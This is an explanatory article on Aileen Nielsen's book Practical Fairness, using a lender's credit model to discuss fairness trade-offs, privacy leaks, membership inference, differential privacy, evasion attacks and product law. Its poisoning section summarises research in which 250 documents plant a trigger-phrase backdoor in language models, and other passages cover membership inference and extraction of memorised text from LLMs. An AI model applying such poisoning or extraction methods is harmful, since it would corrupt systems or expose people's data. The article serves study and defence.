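# Aileen Nielsen on Privacy, Security and Law in Fair Data Models

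## What is Practical Fairness, and why does it count privacy and security as fairness?

*Practical Fairness*, by the lawyer and data scientist Aileen Nielsen, is a manual for engineers who build machine-learning systems like those that lenders, hospitals and courts use to make or guide decisions about people. O'Reilly Media published it in December 2020. Most debate about fair algorithms concerns discrimination, such as whether a system treats women worse than men or Black applicants worse than white ones. Nielsen gives that subject several chapters, but she also counts privacy and security as parts of fairness, and she ends with product design and law.

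Her own training spans the same fields. She studied at Princeton and Chicago, then took a law degree at Yale in 2011 and a master's at Columbia in 2014, according to Harvard Law School's *2025-2026 Visiting Faculty Appointments* (2025). She has worked in physics laboratories, in corporate law, at New York startups and on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, according to DataTalks.Club's *Nielsen Aileen*. She also chaired the New York City Bar Association's Science and Law Committee until 2020, according to RegHorizon's *Aileen Nielsen*. While writing the book, she was a fellow in law and technology at the Center for Law and Economics at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. Her most recent known post is as a visiting assistant professor at Harvard for 2025-2026, teaching privacy law and torts, according to Harvard Law School's *Aileen Nielsen*.

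In the preface to *Practical Fairness* (O'Reilly), Nielsen writes that engineers increasingly notice that their work can be unfair but lack the means to do anything about it. There is a large research literature and there are free tools, but beginners have trouble turning either into a working practice. She wants these readers to be able to spot problems in an employer's data, sort them into distinct categories, and explain them to colleagues who don't write code. She calls the book a practical manual, says she has tried to keep politics out of it, and takes for granted many ideas that a philosopher would debate. Half the royalties go to the American Civil Liberties Union and half to Mercy for Animals. The preface, chapter openings, table of contents, and accompanying code are free, and the rest requires a subscription.

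The first chapter of *Practical Fairness* (2020) opens with three questions that Nielsen thinks every society has to answer: who gets what, how we decide who gets what, and who decides who decides. Philosophers and legislators have long argued over these questions, and Nielsen argues that programmers and designers now answer them too, usually without noticing. An engineer who sets the threshold for approving a loan is deciding how loans are allocated, and the manager who gave the engineer that job has chosen, at least within the company, who makes that decision.

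### A lender's credit model, from data to product

Suppose a lender wants software to judge applications for personal loans. The lender has records of 50,000 past loans, each listing the borrower's income, debts, years in the same job, home address and whether they repaid. These records are the training data. A learning algorithm uses them to adjust a formula until the formula's guesses about repayment come close to what happened. The finished formula is the trained model. It estimates a new applicant's chance of repayment, perhaps 90%, and the lender picks a cutoff above which it will lend.

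Sex and race are protected attributes, traits on which the law restricts different treatment. A lender's model can treat groups differently even if nobody writes a rule about either one. An address can stand in for race, and the records may reflect the habits of earlier loan officers, who chose which borrowers got into the data. Deleting the "sex" column therefore may not stop the model from treating men and women differently.

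The table of contents of O'Reilly's *Practical Fairness* follows the life cycle of such a model. It lists a chapter on choosing and checking data, then three on stages where an engineer can intervene. Pre-processing changes the data before training. For example, the lender might drop a column (which the book calls "Suppression") or give some past records more weight than others ("Reweighting"). In-processing changes the training itself. One method in that chapter, adversarial debiasing, trains a second model to guess each applicant's sex from the first model's output and penalizes the first model when the guesses are correct. Post-processing adjusts the model's results without changing the model, for example by moving a group's cutoff.

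The lender then has to check its work. One chapter covers auditing a model from outside, for example by running it on the same applicant with one detail changed, and another covers explaining a model's outputs. Privacy and security get their own chapters only after these, on how outsiders can extract information from a model or trick it. The last two chapters cover what happens when the model leaves the data team and becomes part of a product that customers use and laws govern.

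### Equity, privacy and security

Privacy and security also come up before those late chapters. Early in the second chapter of *Practical Fairness*, Nielsen asks what a team's targets should be for equity, privacy and security, and whether to set them as numerical quotas or leave them loose on purpose so that the team keeps trying to do better. She likes metrics but warns that people get what they measure and that no single metric can guarantee fairness. In the chapter on data, equity, privacy and security each have their own heading under the choice of a data set.

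Equity differs from equality. Nielsen describes equality as one version of a perfect world, in which everyone has and deserves about the same, with similar houses, equal leisure, and equally good health care and schooling. She points out that this assumes people would look after their health and homes equally well, which she thinks is unlikely. Equity is a less demanding standard, concerned with whether people fare worse because of the group they belong to. Equality would require a lender to offer everyone the same loan, which would soon put it out of business. Under equity, the lender can turn people down as long as it gives the same answer to a woman and a man who are equally likely to repay.

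In the preface, Nielsen groups privacy and security with equity through a set of premises that she hopes nobody will dispute. She writes that we would all like equal opportunities and fair treatment, machines that leave our autonomy and privacy intact, and digital products that make outcomes more robust and secure. The three are connected because a failure in any of them harms people who had no say in the engineer's choices. One applicant loses a loan because of her neighborhood, a second finds that his salary and debts have leaked, and a third pays a higher rate because fraudsters have corrupted the lender's data.

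The parts also interfere with one another. The second chapter, under the heading "Connected Concepts", pairs privacy with security, privacy with equity, equality with security, and accuracy with fairness. In the credit model example, a thief who breaks into the lender's files breaches both its security and its customers' privacy. To find out whether the model turns down too many women, the lender has to know which applicants are women, but a strict view of privacy would rule out collecting that data. Hardening a model against tampering can widen the gap in error rates between groups, a trade-off Nielsen has said she saw in published research. Showing how accuracy and fairness are connected takes some arithmetic.

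### Why complete fairness is out of reach

In May 2022 Nielsen spent a week answering readers' questions for DataTalks.Club's *Practical Fairness* (2022), a book event in an online community of data scientists. When the first reader asked whether 100% fairness was possible, she flatly said no, because people hold many plausible definitions of fairness and in many realistic cases no model can meet all of them.

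An example with two definitions of fairness shows why. Suppose the lender's model sorts applicants into a high band, where 90% repay, and a low band, where 40% do, and that these rates are the same for two groups, A and B. Statisticians call such a model calibrated, and it sounds fair. If 80% of group A would repay and only 60% of group B, perhaps because B's members have had less secure jobs, a larger share of group A falls in the high band. The lender approves the high band and refuses the low one.

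| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved (high band) | 800, of whom 720 repay | 400, of whom 360 repay |
| Refused (low band) | 200, of whom 80 would have repaid | 600, of whom 240 would have repaid |
| Share of reliable payers refused | 80 of 800, or 10% | 240 of 600, or 40% |

A reliable payer in group B is four times as likely to be rejected as one in group A. The lender could fix that with the same scores by approving 450 of the 600 people in B's low band at random, which would lower B's rejection rate for reliable payers to 10%. But 270 of those 450 borrowers would default, and approved borrowers would no longer be equally likely to repay in both groups, since 90% would repay in A and about 64% in B. Better information about applicants might reduce this conflict between equal rejection rates and equal repayment rates, but applicants would lose some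 privacy.

The best-known real case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate for white defendants. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, notes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that COMPAS was nevertheless calibrated. Calibration may be incompatible with equal error rates.

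If no fairness measure is best everywhere, someone has to choose one. Nielsen wrote that the choice depends on which mistakes are most worrying, how high the stakes are, and whether a history of discrimination justifies more than formally equal treatment. She saw no sense in asking whether a medical system is fairer than a credit score, because a wrong treatment can kill and a refused loan does not. The histories also differ. In her view, minorities still face discrimination in credit and women less so, while both groups get worse medical care. Because effort is limited, she would put policing, health care and education ahead of retail and games.

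Nielsen said her legal training draws her to antidiscrimination and fair process, the most basic notions of fairness, on which there are decades of legal guidance. In her view, an algorithm used in a field the law already regulates should at least meet the standards that have long applied there. Credit is such a field, so the lender already has standards to follow.

### Is the definition too wide?

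If "fairness" covers discrimination, data leaks and sabotage, calling a system unfair may no longer make clear what has gone wrong. The lender could encrypt its files, announce progress on fairness, and still refuse women who would have repaid. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 framework for managing AI risk lists security, privacy and the management of bias separately, among seven characteristics of a trustworthy system.

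In *Fair-Enough AI* (2025), the law professors Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky make a related complaint about government documents such as the European Union's AI Act and the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which promise several values at once but rarely specify which should give way. They imagine a court choosing among three tools that predict whether a defendant is dangerous. Option A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants. Option B spreads its errors evenly but makes slightly more of them for everyone. Option C is as accurate as A and as even-handed as B, but only because it uses more sensitive personal data. If accuracy, even-handedness and privacy all count as fairness, a critic can call any of the three unfair, and the lender faces the same choice.

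Equity is hard to define even on its own. The White House document criticized a lender's system for charging more to refinance a student loan when the applicant had attended a historically Black college. Bambauer and Zarsky checked the underlying study, which compared three fictional applicants, identical except that one had attended Howard University, one New Mexico State and one New York University. Howard is historically Black, but it also differs from New York University in entry scores and graduates' earnings. They ask whether the charge of racial bias would hold up if graduates of the mostly white University of Idaho got the same rate as Howard's. They propose that, unless a law has already ranked the values, a developer who weighs them carefully and leaves no needless flaw in any of them has built something fair enough.

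In 2022 Nielsen referred readers to Narayanan's tutorial on the many definitions of fairness, but by 2025 Narayanan thought the whole field had focused on too narrow a question. Narayanan's essay argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would still be worth asking whether a state may jail people for what they might do. Sellers of hiring software advertise that their products pass bias audits, yet Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same recording a much higher score when a bookshelf was added behind the candidate. These points support Nielsen's decision to look beyond discrimination, but they give less support to her adding privacy and security, because Narayanan is most troubled by tools that do not work and decisions that nobody can appeal, and neither is mainly a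 privacy or security problem. Nielsen's closing chapters come closer to these concerns, with headings on due process and the right to an explanation.

Nielsen can fairly answer the charge that her grouping blurs equity, privacy and security, because the second chapter gives each its own measures. The lender's encrypted files would therefore not count toward equity. Keeping the three under one heading also helps one team see where they conflict. Otherwise, a privacy officer could delete the column for sex, and the auditors would later discover that they have no way to test for bias.

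The wide definition also covers cases that a narrow one would miss. In 2022, a reader who worked with sensor data from machinery in the energy sector asked whether fairness applied to it, since the data described no particular groups of people. Nielsen replied that it did, because sensor data can be very sensitive and privacy is "a core pillar of algorithmic fairness". She also asked whether communities of color are subject to more detailed collection of energy data than others.

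Nielsen offers less guidance on ranking. An engineer can start by meeting the legal standard and then attend to the highest stakes, but neither rule settles whether the lender should pick Option C. That depends on how much harm the extra personal data could do once it is in a model.

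## How can a data model leak or be fooled, and what can engineers do?

In the opening of chapter 9 on O'Reilly's site, which covers privacy, Nielsen admits that privacy is hard to define and audit. She writes that organizations tend to settle for "good enough" because data thought to be anonymous may stop being so when technology improves or a new data set comes out. She thinks reasonable precautions are clearly better than nothing, but tools with a mathematical guarantee are better still, since they offer some protection against future developments.

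In May 2022, a reader at DataTalks.Club asked Nielsen about the biggest security risks for data scientists. She said the worst problem she had seen, in a variety of organizations, was carelessness with identifying information. Teams kept it in data sets where nobody needed it and didn't limit what each person could see. Most data scientists she had worked with seemed unaware of re-identification or didn't take it seriously. This is one person's experience, not a survey.

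### Why deleting names may not be enough

Re-identification means linking supposedly anonymous data back to a named person. Suppose the lender deletes the names from its 50,000 loan records, shortens each address to a postal district, and shares the file with a university. If the borrowers are spread evenly over 500 districts, each district has 100. Perhaps five of those have spent eleven years in the same job, and only one of the five earns about $62,000. A colleague who knows that borrower's district, years in the job and income can find his record and learn how much he owes and whether he repaid.

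The lender can't rule this out by studying its own file, because the danger depends on what other people already know. When another reader asked whether data could be 100% secure, Nielsen said no, and listed the amount of "joinable data already out in the world" among the known unknowns. The lender could replace exact incomes with wide bands so that more borrowers look alike, but this would make the file less useful for predicting who repays.

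### Membership inference

A lender that never shares its records can still leak information through its model. Membership inference means working out from a model's outputs whether a person's record was in its training data. For an ordinary loan model, this may reveal only that the person once borrowed money. But if the lender trained the model on customers in a debt-relief program, it reveals that the person was in financial trouble.

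The attack exploits the fact that models often fit their training records better than new ones, and so give more confident answers about them. A common version has five steps:

1. The attacker collects records similar to the lender's.
2. The attacker trains several imitations of the lender's model, called shadow models, each on some of these records but not others.
3. The attacker runs both kinds of record through the shadow models and saves the outputs.
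4. The attacker trains another model, the attack model, to tell from an output whether the record was in the training data.
5. The attacker submits a real person's record to the lender's model and gives the output to the attack model, which guesses whether that person was a member.

The code for chapter 9 applies this method to CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten categories. It trains a target model on 10,000 photographs and, by default, ten shadow models on 10,000 each, drawn from the 40,000 that the target didn't use. It then trains an attack model for each category and prints the accuracy. The published script needs quick repairs before it will run. For example, it imports a file by a name that doesn't match any file in the folder, and a stray line break splits a setting's name in two.

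*Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks* (Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) defines an attack's advantage as twice its accuracy minus 1, so random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Suppose an attack flags 700 of 1,000 members and wrongly flags 400 of 1,000 non-members. It is right about 700 members and 600 non-members, or 65% of the time, so its advantage is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3.

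That number can overstate or understate the privacy risk. If the attacker tests 100,000 people and only 1,000 are members, the same error rates produce 700 correct flags and 39,600 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are right. But an attack that flags 20 of 1,000 members and nobody else has an advantage of only 0.02, even though it identifies those 20 people with certainty. Researchers therefore also report how many members an attack catches when it wrongly flags, for example, 1% of non-members.

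### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy is the kind of mathematical guarantee that Nielsen prefers. It limits how much one person's record can change what a computation reveals. Call the lender's data S, and call the same data without one borrower, Maria, S′. The training procedure A includes some randomness, so it could produce many different models from the same data. It is differentially private, with privacy parameter ε, if for every such pair of data sets and every set T of possible models:

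Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ T]

The rule also holds with S and S′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so an outcome that has a 10% chance without Maria's record has at most a 27% chance with it. Someone who starts out 50% sure that Maria is in the data can become at most 73% sure.

This guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Kulynych and colleagues give a simple upper limit on an attack's advantage, e^ε − 1. At ε = 1 that limit is 1.72, which rules out nothing because no advantage can exceed 1. A tighter limit from the same definition, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), is 0.46 at ε = 1, so the attack with an advantage of 0.3 would still be possible. At ε = 0.1 the tighter limit falls to about 0.05.

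Engineers usually get the guarantee by capping each record's influence on training and adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. Kulynych and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy with logistic regression, a simple model that lenders also use. They used it to predict whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, and whether a Texas hospital patient's charges were above the median. For each setting, they trained 200 models and attacked them. The table gives the advantage as a percentage. The attack in the example above would score 30%.

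| Privacy setting | Census: accuracy | Census: attack's advantage | Hospital: accuracy | Hospital: attack's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 0.09% | 78.3% | 1.39% |
| ε = 10 | 83.2% | 0.09% | 71.1% | 0.52% |
| ε = 1 | 78.0% | 0.08% | 61.8% | 0.05% |

On the census data, setting ε to 1 lowered accuracy by six points to stop an attack that had barely worked without this protection. A lender with an equally simple model might decide that the protection isn't worth the lost accuracy. The argument for accepting the loss is that the researchers used only one fairly basic attack, while the privacy guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

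### Leaks from large language models

Many of the strong early results for membership attacks on language models, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data, came from flawed tests. Researchers had used old Wikipedia articles as members and recent ones as non-members, so an attack could succeed just by recognizing newer writing. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer test by stopping partway through a model's training. Text the model had already processed counted as members and text still to come as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups didn't otherwise differ. None of the six published attacks they tried did significantly better than chance on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

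An attack that takes much more computation does better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to use for comparison. They scored the attack by how often it ranks a random member above a random non-member, where guessing gets 50%. The score stayed below 70% against models of up to a billion parameters that had trained on each text once, as is common. Repetition made the attack stronger. When they halved the data for one small model and trained on it twice, the score rose from 62% to 74%.

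The risk seems higher when a company fine-tunes an existing language model, which means training it further on the company's own documents. An attack in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) averaged 83% on the same scale across six data sets. The Pythia results are therefore little reassurance for a lender that fine-tunes a chatbot on customers' messages.

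Language models can also repeat their training text verbatim, and Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily an attacker can extract a text and how easily membership inference detects it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured extraction from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it short passages from *The Da Vinci Code* and calculated how likely it was to continue each one word for word. To allow for text that any good model could guess, they compared the results with a book by the same author published after the model's training data ended. By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, although only 12.3% could reliably be extracted verbatim within 100,000 tries. A bestseller probably appears many times in the training data, in copies and quotations, so these figures don't apply to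 a loan record that appears once.

### Evasion attacks

In O'Reilly's *ML Models and Security*, the opening of chapter 10, Nielsen defines security narrowly as the problem of releasing a model that an adversary can make behave in ways its makers didn't anticipate. Her example is a model that judged whether photographs of skin lesions showed cancer, and changed its answers when someone rotated the photographs. She credits Beat Buesser, a speaker at a 2018 programming conference, with observing that rotating an image is hardly illegal. She warns that her chapter is not a security checklist, because it omits ordinary cybersecurity and data protection, and the topics it does discuss could fill several books.

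The rotated photograph is an example of evasion, which means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Suppose the lender uses a simple model that adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income, subtracts 3 for every $1,000 of debt, adds 4 for every year in the same job, and approves anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant with an income of $50,000, debts of $4,000 and two years in her job scores 100 − 12 + 8 = 96 and is refused. If she borrows $2,000 from her brother to pay off half the debt and doesn't mention his loan, she scores 102 and is approved, even though she is no more able to repay than before.

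This model has only three inputs, but a model that takes a photograph may have hundreds of thousands. An attacker can change each input by an amount too small to see, always in the direction that helps the attack, and the changes add up to a different answer.

The chapter 10 notebook demonstrates evasion with what appears to be a public data set on whether a room is occupied. It trains a classifier on five sensor readings, including temperature and carbon dioxide, then attacks 50 test records with HopSkipJump, which needs to see only the model's decisions. The notebook compares accuracy before and after the attack and plots how far the readings moved, so a reader can judge whether the altered values still look plausible. It measures accuracy before the attack on the whole test set, but accuracy after the attack on only the 50 records, where a single error changes the figure by two percentage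 points. The published copy contains no results, so readers have to run the notebook to see them.

The main defense is adversarial training. Engineers create altered inputs, label them correctly, and train the model on them too. This takes more computing power, often lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs, and works best against the kinds of alteration the engineers thought of. The lender may find it cheaper to check what applicants say against bank statements, but it would then hold more personal data that could leak.

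### Poisoning attacks

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Suppose a fraud ring takes out 200 small loans, naming the same fake employer on each, and repays them all. If the lender adds these loans to its training data, the model may learn to rate people who work there as very safe borrowers. The ring can then name that employer when it applies for large loans. Researchers call this a backdoor. The model behaves normally until an application contains the trigger, here the employer's name, so the lender's usual accuracy tests would probably miss it.

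Adding more clean records may not stop the 200 loans from corrupting the model, even though they are only 0.4% of the 50,000 records. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding clean data on language models. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text.

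An engineer therefore shouldn't assume that a small percentage of bad data is harmless, at least in a language model. But producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that companies give models before release. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued training it on clean text.

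Engineers can defend against poisoning by checking where records come from, removing suspicious ones, and retraining on data they trust. These checks take staff time, and a filter that removes unusual records may also remove those of honest people. If the lender discards the records of applicants with unusual job histories, it could lose data on many recent immigrants and train a model that makes poor predictions about them.

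### When equity, privacy and security conflict

Kulynych and colleagues also attacked small neural networks, which are more flexible than logistic regression, and found that membership inference succeeded at different rates for different racial groups. In experiments with artificial data, the gap grew as the less common group got smaller. A low average can hide such a gap. One network trained on the census data gave the attack an average advantage of just 0.4%, yet the differences between groups were too large to be chance.

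The gap is also difficult to measure, as Nielsen's remark about auditing suggests. Kulynych and colleagues tested measurement methods on models that ignored their training data and so could not leak anything. One method still gave an advantage of about 4% for a group of 50 people. An auditor using it could wrongly accuse the lender of exposing a minority.

With differential privacy, the researchers could no longer detect differences between groups in how well the attack worked. However, they cite earlier research in which private training widened differences in accuracy between groups. A lender using this method could therefore protect its minority customers' records better but judge their applications less accurately.

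Making a model fairer can also weaken privacy if an attacker can compare it with the original. In *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognize smiles in photographs of celebrities, using data heavily skewed by gender, and then applied a method that evened out the results for men and women. The accuracy of membership inference fell from 59.8% on the original model to 53.2% on the fairer one, but rose to 60.6% when the attacker could compare the two models' answers. The comparison helped much more with guessing gender. An attacker who saw only the models' outputs was right 56.5% of the time with the original model, 47.5% with the fairer one, and 75.2% with both.

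The comparison works because the correction shifts the model's confidence differently for different groups, and differently for training records than for new ones. An attacker could get both sets of answers by querying the model before and after an update. The lender can make this harder by withdrawing the old model, or by giving applicants a yes or no instead of an exact score. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern with several fairness methods. But an earlier study by Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri, mostly of decision trees, found that fairness methods made even ordinary attacks more successful. The effect seems to depend on the type of model.

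There is less evidence for a trade-off between hardening a model and treating groups equally. Nielsen told DataTalks.Club readers that she had seen this trade-off in published research, but she didn't name the papers. Tian and colleagues cite research that found fairer models easier to attack, but that doesn't show that hardening a model makes it less fair.

For example, suppose the lender responds to hidden loans from relatives by raising its cutoff from 100 points to 105. It had been refusing 10% of reliable payers in group A and 40% in group B. If 5% of A's reliable payers and 15% of B's score between 100 and 105, it now refuses 15% and 55%, and the gap grows from 30 percentage points to 40. If the same share of each group's reliable payers falls in that range, the gap stays the same. Nielsen said that such trade-offs are sometimes too small to matter, and the lender can check by counting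 the past borrowers in that range before it moves the cutoff.

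## What does a fair product owe people, and why not leave it to the market?

A lender that has tested its credit model for bias, leaks and weak spots still has to build it into a product, perhaps an app that answers applicants within a minute. In the opening of chapter 11 on O'Reilly's site, Nielsen points out that a data team's work ends up in products such as a game, a report that managers use to allocate resources, or software that salespeople offer to small government offices. She thinks the people who write code and train models must consider which products their work makes possible. She also wants those in charge of a product to feel responsible for how customers use it after release, and to have guidelines they can act on.

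She mentions employee protests over government contracts for uses such as immigration control and warfare as a sign that engineers already feel some of this responsibility. She considers the protests at Google successful and those at Amazon less so. The best-known Google protest, in 2018, was against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025.

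### What borrowers can reasonably expect

Several of the chapter's headings in O'Reilly's table of contents concern what users may expect: clear communication, respect for private life, and security promises with stated limits. The lender could tell applicants that software will score them, which records it uses, and how to ask for a person to review the result. It could also admit that even if its files are encrypted, an outsider may learn something about borrowers from the model's outputs.

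Expectations are an unreliable standard, though, because they change. *Privacy Nicks* (2024), a law review article, argues that privacy law helps normalize surveillance when it bases its thresholds on social norms, since people get used to small intrusions. Suppose the lender asks for bank statements this year, live access to the account next year, and the phone's location the year after. Each step on its own might not surprise anyone. The lender could instead compare each new request with what borrowers agreed to when they signed up.

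It is less clear what people expect when only a machine is watching. Suppose the app has a chatbot that asks about an applicant's divorce or illness, and no employee reads the answers. Nielsen addressed the general question in *Can AI, as Such, Invade Your Privacy?* (2025), which Harvard Law School lists as an experimental study of the social side of surveillance. Other researchers' results are mixed. Mikhailova and Söderlund's *When Being Human Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments, with 378 participants in total, in which people saw human service agents as more invasive than non-human ones. But in the four studies in Schlund and Zitek's *I'll be Watching You* (2021), people felt more invaded when AI monitored them than when human managers did. The difference may be partly because workers can't avoid monitoring as easily as customers can leave a shop.

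Feeling at ease with a machine can also be risky. People reveal sensitive information more readily to computers than to other people, as an essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) notes, so an applicant might tell the chatbot about an illness that she would hide from a loan officer. The lender would then hold that information and might also infer things she never disclosed. Nielsen has argued that "too accurate AI" could soon do substantial harm to individuals and also harm society, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Too accurate AI* (2025), though accurate AI might also be part of the solution. An applicant may object if a lender's model infers from her card payments that she is pregnant, even when the inference is correct.

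### Keeping control after release

Other headings cover record keeping, expert help, product updates, verification, and tracking downstream users. Suppose the lender discovers in June that an update in March made the model misread part-time wages. To find the people it wrongly refused, the lender needs a record of which version scored each application, with what data and cutoff.

A lender that sells its model has less control over how the model is used. A company that screens tenants might use the scores to choose renters, even though the lender tested the model only on loans. The lender could limit uses by contract, require buyers to report errors, and run the model on its own servers so that it can cut off a buyer who breaks the terms. If it hands over a copy instead, it has little more than the contract to rely on.

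### Whom the product serves badly

The chapter also has headings on products that work better for privileged people and on dark patterns, designs that steer users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The app might work smoothly for salaried applicants with long credit histories but repeatedly reject the documents of people paid in cash. Testing only the model would miss this, because those applicants may give up before the model scores them.

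A dark pattern can likewise make a product unfair even when its model is fair. Suppose the app adds $200 of insurance to every loan and hides the button that removes it. If 10% of group A and 30% of group B end up with insurance they didn't want, borrowers pay an average of $20 extra in A and $60 extra in B, even if the model approves both groups fairly. The lender would have to audit what people pay as well as whom it approves.

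### A duty of loyalty

The chapter's "Fiduciary Obligations" section discusses an idea from older professions. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, must act in the interest of the person who relies on them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries". He reasons that users can't see what a company does with their data, depend on its services, and hand the data over because the company invites their trust, so the company should owe them care, confidentiality and loyalty. Its duties would be narrower than a doctor's. It could still make money from the data, but not by using it against the people who supplied it.

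For example, the lender could use an applicant's income to decide whether she can afford a loan. But it would probably breach a duty of loyalty if it raised her rate because three other lenders had just refused her and she looked desperate.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen criticized the proposal in 2019. Directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and a company that depends on targeted advertising makes more money when users reveal more. Khan and Pozen doubted that such a company could be loyal to both users and shareholders, and feared that the proposal would distract from stronger remedies, such as breaking up dominant firms or restricting their business models. Balkin replied in 2020 that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so obeying a legal duty to users would no more betray shareholders than obeying a pollution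 rule does. He also thought governments could use antitrust law as well.

Balkin's reply addresses the formal conflict between the two duties, but in practice a court would still have to decide when ordinary profit-seeking becomes disloyal. That is especially awkward for lenders, because their interest income comes directly from borrowers and American courts generally treat lenders and borrowers as parties bargaining at arm's length.

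### Four reasons not to wait for the market

A duty of loyalty would need a law behind it, and Nielsen thinks fairness in general does too. Chapter 12 opens, on O'Reilly's site, with a deliberately provocative claim: the "ultimate arbiter" of which kinds of fairness count in machine learning is the law, and we should be glad of it. She gives four reasons why competition and reputation won't be enough, each of which applies to the lender:

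- People buy for economic reasons. Most borrowers will take the cheapest loan without asking how the lender treats other applicants.
- They lack the information and training to choose fairly even if they want to. A woman who gets one refusal can't tell whether the model refuses too many women.
- The people an unfair product hurts most may have little influence in its market. Applicants whom the lender turns away aren't its customers, so it has no business to lose from them.
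- Digital products shape markets and culture as well as responding to them. Someone who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, so the next model may refuse her too.

A serious reply to this comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1957 that discrimination costs money and so gives less prejudiced competitors an advantage. In the earlier example, the lender refused 600 people in group B, of whom 240 would have repaid. If each repaid loan earns $100, a rival that could pick out those 240 would make $24,000 by lending to them.

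But the rival needs a better way to tell the reliable payers from the 360 people who would default. With the existing scores, a lender that loses $600 on each default would lose an average of $320 on each loan to people in the low band. Approving 450 of them at random would equalize the two groups' rejection rates for reliable payers, but it would cost $144,000. Lenders can therefore lose business to competitors when their unfairness comes from prejudice or poor prediction, but they gain a competitive advantage when it saves them money.

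### The privacy paradox

Nielsen gives the privacy paradox as an example of people buying against their values. People tend to say they care deeply about privacy, but in experiments they generally won't pay even small amounts for it. A defender of markets can respond that the same finding may mean that people don't value privacy much, and that the market already gives them what they want.

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argued in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that people don't contradict themselves when they say they value privacy but give away personal data. A shopper who gives a store her email address for a discount has judged one small risk in one setting, while her statement to a pollster that privacy matters is about its value in general. She also can't keep track of hundreds of companies or foresee what they will do with her data, so her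 choices are poor evidence of how much she values privacy.

Nielsen has since largely accepted this. In a footnote to *Taboo and Technology* (2024), she calls "paradox" an unfortunate shorthand and describes the arguments against it, citing Solove's, as convincing. She also reviews evidence that money is a bad measure of how much people value privacy. In one survey, the median American would pay $5 a month to protect their data but would want $80 to give access to it. The second figure is sixteen times the first, while for ordinary goods it is usually two or three times. In an experiment, students at the University of Zurich chose whether fellow students would see their IQ or body fat percentage. When they traded one disclosure against another, 63% made consistent choices, but most did not once money was involved.

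Solove's objection therefore takes away Nielsen's best-known example of people acting against their values, but it barely weakens her case against relying on the market. If buyers can't judge how a disclosure will harm them, companies have little reason to compete on protecting them. Solove and Hartzog (2024) reach a similar conclusion about law. They expect people to give away their data even when they control it, and want the law to regulate the system that collects it. A larger gap is that the paradox concerns only privacy, so it is weak evidence on whether borrowers would pay more to a lender that treats groups equally.

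### Do people accept a market in personal data?

American privacy law has mostly relied on notice and consent, in which a company publishes its terms and treats people who use the service as having agreed. Nielsen (2020) observes in *Do Markets Make Sense for Personal Data?* that this approach assumes personal data can work as a market good. Her later experiments tested whether ordinary people see it that way.

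For *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets*, Nielsen (2021) recruited 346 US adults online in January 2021 and analyzed the answers of the 295 who passed two comprehension checks. Participants read about John, whose successful website has attracted an offer from a data broker. The site served college alumni in some versions and people trading auto parts in others. Some participants were told that such data sells for about a cent per user, some could click to find out, and the rest got no price. All then said what John should charge, from a tenth of a cent to $1,000 per data point, or that he shouldn't sell.

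More than 40% refused to name a price, whichever version they read. Over 85% of those who could click to see the market rate did so, and 40% of that group still refused, so not knowing the rate doesn't explain the refusals. Letting John share the proceeds with his users didn't reduce the refusals. Among people who did name a price, the median was about ten times the market rate. The type of website made no difference to how distressing people found the sale.

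That study had no ordinary product for comparison, so Nielsen added one in the first of two experiments for *Taboo and Technology*. In July 2022 she asked 741 US adults what John should charge for either his users' data or some unused paper. When the usual price was $5, 42.5% refused to price the data and 7.9% refused to price the paper. When it was $25, the figures were 37.0% and 8.1%.

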